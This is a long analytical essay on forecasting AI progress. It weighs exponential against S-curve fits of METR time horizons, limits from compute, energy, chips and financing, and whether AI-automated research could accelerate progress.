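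The date also gives a rough estimate of the ceiling, which is twice the horizon at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) recorded METR's estimates from that summer as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Kwa and colleagues put o3 slightly higher. If the fitted curve passed near these points, horizons should level off at about three to four hours.

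Ge and colleagues also built a second model, in which ability is the product of a "base" component and a "reasoning" component. The base component reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The reasoning component reaches its inflection point on 6 June 2026. This model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

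Ge and colleagues tried three versions of the second model, with different kinds of curve for the components. The version with S-curves had by far the lowest mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and measured horizons). Its error was also lower than that of METR's exponential, but the second model has more adjustable parameters, and Ge and colleagues say that this comparison isn't rigorous.

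### What happens when S-curves multiply

A product of S-curves can keep growing after some of them have levelled off. Ge and colleagues prove this for k curves whose inflection points are spaced α apart. The product is f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where x is time and σ is the same S-shaped function as before.

Suppose three components are multiplied together, and each doubles every 12 months while it is far below its ceiling. Growth rates add when quantities multiply, so the product doubles every four months. It doubles every six months after the first component levels off and every 12 months after the second does, and it stops growing when the third does. If enough time passes between one component leveling off and the next, the product has reached at least a quarter of its maximum by the time the last component passes its inflection point.

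In this setting, the percentage growth rate can only fall. METR's doubling time has shortened from seven months to 3.6, and no fixed set of S-curves that all started at the beginning can produce that shortening. A new component would have to join partway through, and reasoning in 2024 is the obvious candidate. This supports splitting ability into two components, but it makes the forecast of a plateau less convincing, because a third component could join just as the second did. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless there is another significant breakthrough.

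### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

The choice of curve also depends on how the fit measures error. METR fits its trend line to the logarithm of the horizon, so predicting twice the true value is the same size of error for every model. Ge and colleagues fitted their first S-curve to the horizon itself. Suppose a curve predicts twice the true horizon for both GPT-2 (two seconds) and o3 (110 minutes). The squared error for o3 is then about 11 million times as large as for GPT-2, so a fit to raw time depends mainly on the last few models.

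Fitting the curves to the logarithms of the horizons instead of to the minutes themselves can change which curve fits best. In an invented example, five models, released a year apart, have horizons of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 100 minutes. The exponential fits the logarithms best, and the S-curve fits the minutes best.

| Year | Measured horizon (minutes) | Exponential | S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
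| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| 3 | 64 | 43.9 | 63.8 |
| 4 | 100 | 145.6 | 100.1 |
| Total squared error in minutes | | 2,493 | 3.3 |
| Total squared error in doublings | | 0.74 | 3.2 |

The S-curve fits far better when errors are measured in minutes, and the last model alone accounts for 84% of the exponential's error. If errors are measured in doublings instead, the exponential fits better, because the S-curve is off by a factor of three for the first model.

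Both methods are defensible. The newest models matter most for judging whether progress is slowing now, but their measurements are also the least reliable, and an error that lowered only their results would look the same as the start of a plateau. METR's original task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number to 31 days before Ge and colleagues published their analysis, which used the older data. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a later correction to the calculation cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

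Ge and colleagues also judged each curve on the same models they had used to fit it. An S-curve with an extremely high ceiling is practically an exponential, so if both curves are fitted and scored with the same measure of error, the best S-curve can never do worse on past data than the best exponential. We would expect the S-curve to fit slightly better even if no bend had occurred. Ge and colleagues list both problems among their limitations and are much more cautious there than in their title, calling a plateau "a highly plausible alternative" to continued exponential growth, not a definitive rebuttal of it.

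Testing how well a curve predicts data that wasn't used to fit it is more informative. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 with eight kinds of curve. For METR's horizons, it fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and checked the predictions for the next six months. Then it added one more model and repeated the process. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines through the logarithms of the horizons, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, so each group followed its own exponential. The test is good evidence that progress sped up, but none of the eight curves levels off, so it couldn't show whether a curve that does would have predicted better.

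### How the predicted plateau fared

The ceiling implied by the first S-curve, three to four hours, proved too low almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, already had an estimated horizon of about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the analysis, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. That estimate is noisy, but even the lower end of its confidence interval, reduced by 20%, is 4.2 hours, which is still above the ceiling.

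The second model is harder to judge, because it put the last inflection point in June 2026. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate has halved by its inflection point, so a horizon that used to double every four months should by then have been doubling every eight, and more slowly after that. METR's doubling time in November was 3.6 months, but that figure covers a longer period, so a slowdown that began in the summer might hardly affect it yet. The Epoch Capabilities Index is more up to date, and its record score that month was above the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also found no strong diminishing returns in its study of Anthropic. So the plateau had not appeared five months after the predicted inflection point, though one could still begin later.

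Some abilities lag behind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This shows low ability at that task, but to show a plateau, METR would have to repeat such tests over time and find that the results had stopped improving.

### Why the ceiling is so hard to see from below

The term 1 − x/K slows growth in the logistic equation. Armstrong argues in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that forecasting an S-curve means estimating the strength of this term, which may be invisible in the early data. The next table shows how the slowing grows for a quantity that starts far below its ceiling and at first doubles every four months.

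| Share of the ceiling reached | Shortfall below the original exponential | Doubling time at the current growth rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% (inflection point) | 50% | 8 months |
| 90% | 90% | 40 months |

At a tenth of its ceiling, the curve is only 10% below the exponential, a gap too small to detect with a single measurement as uncertain as the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the 50% gap at the inflection point would be hard to see in one model's result, although a series of models might show it. The warning would also be short, because this curve takes only about 13 months to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half.

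John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* shows how hard it can be to estimate where a curve will level off. Cook generated points from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added a little noise, and used a standard fitting program to estimate the ceiling. With data only up to the inflection point, the program failed to find an answer. With data well past it, the estimates still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with slightly more data they narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18. Adding more points within the same period made successful estimates more precise, but didn't help when the program had failed. Forecasting AI progress is harder because, unlike Cook's points, the data may not come from a logistic curve.

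Sandberg and colleagues (2021) found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that S-curves often fit past data well but predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. When the data stop before the inflection point, the fits tend to place it near the present and the ceiling near twice the current level. This can happen when the last few measurements are slightly low by chance. The best fit then bends at about the present, because a curve with a much later inflection point would look exponential and miss the dip, while one that bent much earlier would contradict the recent growth. Ge and colleagues' first result matches this pattern closely, because its inflection point was eight months before they published.

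Sandberg and colleagues include forecasts of peak oil among their examples. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that oil output in the United States would peak around 1970. Output then fell for decades, until fracking raised it above the old peak. So even a clear bend in a curve doesn't guarantee a permanent ceiling, because a new technology can start another S-curve.

### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

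Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that AI progress will level off eventually. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), he objects that people use this fact to dismiss forecasts without saying when progress will level off. He gives three examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would steady, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency, in its yearly World Energy Outlook, kept predicting that the growth of solar power would slow down, but it didn't. He ranks Ge and colleagues first among the three, for the reasons given above.

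He also describes a trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, each improving until it neared its limits and another replaced it. The last reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor. Alexander thinks a good engineer and a good economist could have predicted this from what they knew about engines and budgets. Someone who looked only at the record speeds would have seen several earlier slowdowns, all of them temporary.

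Alexander proposes using Lindy's Law when we don't understand the cause of a trend. This is the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote. If we are at a random moment in the trend's life, the chance that it ends within s more years is s / (7 + s). For two years this is 2/9, or 22%, and for seven years it is 50%.

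The answer depends on when we start counting. Alexander says the relevant period is the time since the trend last changed shape, and METR's trend sped up in about 2024. If we start two years before the essay instead of seven, the chance that the trend changes within two more years rises from 22% to 50%. The rule also doesn't predict the direction of the change, so the trend could speed up again.

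Another objection is that an exponential trend may use up whatever keeps it going. A book that people have read for a century doesn't become harder to read each year, but every tenfold increase in an AI trend may need much more money, electricity or data than the last. Forecasting that an exponential will last "as long again" is less cautious than it sounds, because it means repeating the entire multiplication from a much higher starting point. Seven more years of tenfold annual growth would turn a 12-hour horizon into one of about 60,000 working years. Sandberg and colleagues also urge caution with this kind of reasoning.

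Alexander's three examples are also all of people who predicted the end of a trend too early. A list of trends that people extrapolated for too long would be just as easy to compile. It could include von Foerster's curve for world population and the price of nails, which fell by about 90% through a series of innovations and then stopped falling in the middle of the twentieth century. Neither list shows how often trends outlast forecasts of their end. Alexander's examples do show that knowing growth must end is almost useless for predicting when it will. That is his main point, and the failure of the June 2025 inflection point supports it.

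### When will the next S-curve start?

If progress is a chain of S-curves, its future depends on when the next curve begins. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps towards today's language models as neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. The gaps after 1967 are 43, seven, five and two years. The recent steps may be on the list partly because they are recent, so the shrinking gaps don't necessarily mean that breakthroughs are arriving faster. In 50 years, someone might count everything since 2017 as one step. The 43-year gap shows that the next curve doesn't have to start as soon as the last one flattens.

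Alexander and Ge et al. both say that a good forecast requires knowing what drives the trend. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, bases its forecast on such a cause. Like Redwood Research, it predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning has less room to expand, and it dates the slowdown to 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not arrived by November 2026, but the forecast runs through 2027. A forecast like this has an advantage over a fitted inflection date, because people can check whether the supposed cause is happening before the curve bends.

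## Is it spending and computing power that grow exponentially, rather than ability?

Growth in computing power is a cause of AI progress that people can check, but it is also the basis of a common argument against calling that progress exponential. If ability rises only with the logarithm of the resources used, each equal gain in ability requires multiplying those resources by the same factor. Spending and computing power then grow exponentially while ability grows linearly.

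### What each step of improvement costs

The argument usually starts from scaling laws. A common form is L = L₀ + a × C^(−α), where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used to train it, and a is a constant. L₀ is the error that no model can avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the avoidable error, L − L₀, falls as computing power grows.

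In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, the philosopher Toby Ord says that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. That corresponds to an α of 0.05, since 2^(1/0.05) is 2²⁰, or about a million. The table shows how much computing power each equal step of improvement requires under this law.

| Avoidable error | Computing power needed | Increase over the previous step |
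| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1 | |
| 90% | 8 | 8-fold |
| 80% | 87 | 11-fold |
| 70% | 1,250 | 14-fold |
| 60% | 27,000 | 22-fold |
| 50% | 1 million | 38-fold |

These returns are even worse than logarithmic ones, because each further reduction in error of the same size requires multiplying computing power by a larger factor than the last. If computing power grows fivefold a year, the avoidable error falls by about 8% a year and takes more than eight years to halve.

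But error in predicting text is a poor measure of ability. Fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied training compute about 20,000 times between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, which under this law cuts the avoidable error by only 39%. METR's time horizon grew 3,300-fold over the same period. Better algorithms account for part of that growth, but a modest fall in error can clearly accompany a very large change in what a model can do.

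The best evidence for logarithmic returns comes from combined benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues found that models' ability scores rise by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in training compute. As with the ECI, though, steady gains in these scores correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, compared time horizon with training compute in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. When they plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of compute, the points fell close to a straight line over a roughly 10,000-fold range. The horizon is therefore approximately a power of computing power, h ∝ C^γ, and grows exponentially whenever computing power does. Most of these horizons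 are estimates from benchmark scores, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, though less after a correction for how much text each model had learned from.

So for the same models, ability can rise with the logarithm of computing power when measured in points, but much faster when measured in hours.

### How fast the inputs are growing

There is much less doubt about the inputs. The next table gives the rates in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026.

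| Input | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 1.7 years |

If developers spend 3.5 times as much each year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year, which is within Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold for the actual rate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), if the trend continued until 2030, developers could train models with about 3,000 times as much computing power as today's.

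Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models, that it doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 6.3. An Epoch AI newsletter essay gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability, including levels that other models had already reached. Catching up is usually easier than reaching a level first, so this figure may be a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

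Training compute is growing fivefold a year. Combined with Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress, this gives 50-fold yearly growth in effective compute, and Epoch's range for algorithmic progress gives between 10-fold and 250-fold. Effective compute could therefore be doubling every 1.5 to 3.6 months.

### From effective compute to ability

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, examine in *From AGI to ASI* what this growth could mean for AI beyond human level. They multiply three annual growth rates: 1.5-fold for chip performance per dollar, 2.5-fold for investment in computing hardware, and threefold for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Another decade at that rate would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

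They leave open whether ability would grow at the same rate. If new capabilities increase in proportion to effective compute, ability grows exponentially. If each equal gain requires ten times as much effective compute, ability grows linearly. They also consider "anything in-between" possible. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold each year, and ability rises with the square of the number of tenfold increases, counting the starting point as one. Ability goes from 1 to 4, 9 and 16 in three years. The yearly gains get bigger, but the percentage growth falls from 300% to 125% and then 78%, so ability grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially.

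Which of these outcomes occurs depends on how much ability each increase in effective compute produces, and that depends partly on the kind of problem. A program that tries every combination of n yes-or-no choices has to check 2ⁿ of them, so ten times as much computing lets it handle only about 3.3 more choices. Exponential growth in computing power then gives linear growth in the size of problem it can solve. But if a job consists of many separate parts, such as checking a million documents, ten times as much computing does ten times as much work. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. A better method can make a problem of the first kind much easier, so nobody can calculate ability from computing power alone.

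The answer also depends on whether we measure how much work AI can do or how difficult that work is. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and algorithms would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by a factor of at least four every year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. The amount of such work that a fixed budget buys would grow exponentially, although the hardest problem AI could solve might not change.

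Genewein and colleagues cite how quickly models have improved on many benchmarks and reached the top scores as evidence that abilities have recently grown faster than linearly. This evidence is weak, because benchmark scores can rise at an increasing rate even when ability rises steadily. The results from Llama and Qwen are more useful, but they apply only to time horizons.

### Computing power spent on answers

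Developers pay for training once and can spread the cost over every use of the model, but they pay for computing power again with every answer. Reasoning models use much more of it per answer than earlier models did. Ord argues in a series of essays, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from this extra computing power. He also finds that reinforcement learning yields much less improvement for the same computing power than either initial training or longer answers. If he is right, some of the recent progress has made each use of a model more expensive, which a chart of ability against time doesn't show.

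In December 2025, Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs were growing exponentially along with METR's time horizons. He pointed out that in about seven years, models had become 4,000 times as large and the amount of text they generate per task had grown about 100,000-fold. If a model's horizon triples and the cost of a task at that length also triples, the AI's cost per hour of equivalent human work stays the same. If the cost rises faster than the horizon, AI becomes less competitive with people even as its horizon grows.

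METR had published a chart of how several models' horizons rise with the budget for each task. For each model, Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. At the models' cheapest points, this ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The hourly cost then rose steeply for longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, while o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Even at their cheapest points, models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour.

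Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but he lists serious weaknesses. The evidence covers only a few models, he didn't plot their costs against release date, and the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimated from an older, more expensive model.

Ord's calculation can also overstate the cost of a task. The chart shows the most a model may spend on any task, which can be far more than a typical task costs. Raising this limit lets the model finish some very long tasks, and those successes raise its 50% horizon. Dividing the limit by the new horizon then treats the cost of a very long task as the cost of a much shorter one. In METR's records of individual attempts, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29, far less than Ord's method implies.

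Those records suggest that the cost of a task has risen roughly in line with its length. Successful attempts at tasks close to a model's horizon cost around 3% of what a person would charge, and this share has not trended upward with newer models. Models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, so 3% is probably too low for typical work. But even when attempts that cost more than 1/32 of the human price count as failures, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. Rising hourly costs therefore don't explain most of the recent growth in horizons.

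Falling prices limit the delay before a record result becomes affordable. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is 13-fold. A result that costs ten times too much would become affordable after about 17 months at the slowest of these rates and 11 months at the fastest. The delay would keep growing, as Ord expects, only if each new record cost a larger multiple of the affordable price than the last.

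### Electricity, chips, data and money

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice what they use now (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts, about as much as Great Britain's peak demand. Grids may be a tighter limit than power stations. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long (O'Sullivan, *Data centers and AI*, 2026).

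OpenAI's growth shows how soon these limits could matter. The company had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. It expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, and capacity kept tripling, OpenAI would have 36 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and 108 a year later. According to O'Sullivan, the agency forecasts 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity worldwide by the end of the decade. If that forecast is right, OpenAI's growth would have to slow by about 2029. The forecast could be too low, since the agency's outlook repeatedly underestimated solar power, but only a large error would delay the limit by more than a year or two.

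The supply of chips leads to a similar date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025. Leading developers have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of this computing power. If two companies start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years, after which they can't grow faster than the supply.

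To keep up fourfold growth, total investment in AI chips and data centres would then have to more than double every year. Epoch AI expects this investment to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If it reached $1 trillion in 2027 and then only doubled each year, it would be $8 trillion in 2030 and $64 trillion in 2033, more than half of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically.

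Developers have also increased training compute by making training runs longer. Epoch AI found that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers were on course to reach that limit around 2027. If training time stopped growing and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and would double every 6.5 months instead of every 5.2.

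Data may be less of a barrier than the supply of human text suggests. Training datasets have grown 2.5-fold a year, much faster than people write new text, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Models that learn repeatedly from their own unselected output can get worse, but developers can use extra computing power to produce better answers and then train on the best ones. They can also let models practise in simulations. Both methods make up for scarce data but need more computing power.

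Much of the money for this expansion is borrowed. In November 2026, the Bank of England warned that the scale of AI financing was making the global financial system more vulnerable to setbacks. The Bank estimates that AI-related bond sales by the largest cloud companies will more than double in 2026 to over $305 billion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, and three more doublings would bring it to 64% if total bond sales stayed the same. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) puts the companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, but this includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt.

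Borrowing can continue to grow if revenue does. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, although Epoch AI considers that pace almost certainly unsustainable. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Strong sales would pay for more expansion, but if lenders lost confidence, the growth of computing power could slow well before electricity or chips ran short.

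### What would happen if the inputs slowed down?

Whitfill and colleagues modeled how slower growth in computing power would affect time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is computing power. A improves through experiments, which also need computing power, according to the equation dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ. E is the computing power for experiments, λ sets how much increasing E helps, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. If E grows by a constant percentage, A eventually does too, at λ/β times the rate of E. Slower growth in computing power therefore also slows algorithmic progress. If computing power grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double.

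OpenAI's own forecasts show its spending growing more slowly from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the model predicts that a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than a simple extrapolation suggests. The model assumes that computing power, rather than the number of researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from AI doing the research.

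The model has not fitted events since then well. In the original data, OpenAI's computing power and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. Horizons now grow about tenfold a year, so under the model computing power should have sped up to match, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew only about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. Something else must have added to progress, perhaps reinforcement learning or better data. The forecast dates are therefore probably too late, although slower growth in computing power could still slow progress from its new, faster pace.

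A rough calculation shows how large the effect might be. Suppose that the 11.25-fold yearly growth in effective compute calculated by Genewein and colleagues is what produces the current gains of 14 ECI points and a tenfold longer horizon each year. If ECI points and the logarithm of the horizon both rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, slower growth would have these results:

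| Scenario | Effective compute per year | ECI points per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Present rates continue | 11.25-fold | 14 | 3.6 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 8.7 | 5.8 months |
| Spending stops growing and algorithms improve at half the rate | 2.6-fold | 5.5 | 9.2 months |

In all three scenarios, ability grows linearly in ECI points and exponentially in hours. If the inputs grow exponentially but at a slower rate, ability grows more slowly on both measures, but the curves keep the same shape. The last row is plausible because the largest efficiency gains depend on growing computing power, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

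The shape changes only if effective compute stops growing exponentially. Suppose algorithms stop improving and companies add as much computing power each year as they had at the start. Effective compute doubles in the first year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four. At the rates above, each doubling adds about four ECI points, so the ECI score rises more and more slowly. The horizon nearly doubles each time effective compute doubles, so it rises by about the same number of hours every year. Starting from 12 hours, it would reach about 23 hours after one year, 45 after three and 87 after seven.

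## Does AI research done by AI make progress speed up?

If spending on computing power stops growing, progress has to come mostly from better algorithms. Until recently, people did nearly all the work of finding them, but AI could take over that work. Each improvement would then give a developer more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and they would find the next improvement sooner. Whether this feedback loop makes progress speed up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

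### More researchers, harder problems

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithmic progress can describe both effects if we replace computing power for experiments with research effort, R. The growth rate of AI software quality, A, is then proportional to R^λ × A^(−β), where A is how much work a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power.

If λ is 0.6, twice the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. One possible reason is that researchers duplicate one another's work. If β is 0.5, improvements become harder to find as software gets better, and each doubling of A slows progress by 29% unless effort rises too.

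As long as people do the research, companies can keep A growing exponentially by hiring more of them each year. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as good supplies twice the effort, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays exponential only if they are equal. The table assumes that λ = 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

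| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
| Time to improve a thousandfold | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Time to improve a millionfold | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| Later course | Infinite after 7.5 years | Exponential | Ever slower |

Each doubling takes 6.7% less time than the last if β is 0.5, which makes growth hyperbolic, but 7.2% more time if β is 0.7. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that diminishing returns of this kind could prevent the intelligence explosion that Good expected.

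Automation can also speed up progress temporarily. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by ten and then never gets better at research, while companies keep hiring as before. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, progress at first becomes four times as fast. But the easy discoveries also run out sooner, so the growth rate falls back towards its old value. Software approaches 16 times the quality it would otherwise have had, which is a one-time gain of four doublings.

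People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for all of these cases, which causes confusion. METR (2026) noted in July that some people mean any feedback from AI to AI research, others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean research that needs no humans. AI could do all the research and still produce growth like that in the last column.

### Estimates from past research

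Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines which case holds. It uses r, the number of times software doubles when the total research to date doubles. In the model above, r is λ/β, so progress speeds up if r is above 1. Since r also describes research by people, past data can give an estimate.

Most of the data come from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers in several fields.

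| Field | Estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error from less data | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Forethought also makes a rough estimate of r for algorithms of all kinds. Their median efficiency on large problems rose by about 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States rose by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. Forethought then allows for gains that multiply with better training methods, and for progress that adds new abilities rather than just making existing ones take less compute. Each might double r. Its best guess for r is between 1 and 4.

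These numbers are uncertain. A headcount doesn't measure how good the researchers were, and the 90% range for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of the five fields, runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The two possible doublings are judgements rather than measurements. The biggest problem is that researchers in all these fields had more computing power every year, which may account for some of the progress. Forethought therefore cuts its estimate for research on a fixed stock of chips to between 0.5 and 2, a range that includes both outcomes.

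Training time is another obstacle, because a new frontier model can take months to train and nobody can use it until training ends. Forethought expects this to delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a developer could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model.

Even a loop that slows down could be fast at first. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, and software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. With r at 3, the doubling time would fall from a month to under five days after four more doublings. The doubling time couldn't keep falling, because r has to decline as software approaches the physical limits of the hardware, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

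### Chips and chip factories

AI could also improve the hardware. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop in which AI designs better chips, and a chip-production loop in which AI and robots build more of them. The odds in the table are Forethought's very rough guesses at how likely each loop would be to speed up by itself. They leave out regulation and conflict.

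| Loop | Main delay | Odds of speeding up | Room for growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Months to train a model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and make the new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

The odds are highest for the slowest loop because robots don't need new ideas to copy themselves. Twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, so growth is exponential as long as raw materials last. Any improvement in their design would speed it up. In chip technology, each doubling of research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, a much better return than in software. But part of that research consists of physical experiments, which AI can't do just by thinking.

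The loops can also combine. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at 75% for software and chip technology together, and at 90% for all three loops. In one of its scenarios, a burst of software progress fades after about a thousandfold gain, followed by slower growth from the hardware loops. On a chart, the end of the burst would look like the top of an S-curve.

### What METR found at Anthropic

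METR's assessment of Anthropic is the first detailed outside look at how much AI speeds up research inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

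METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Given doubts about the measure itself, METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The newer, unreleased internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

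METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

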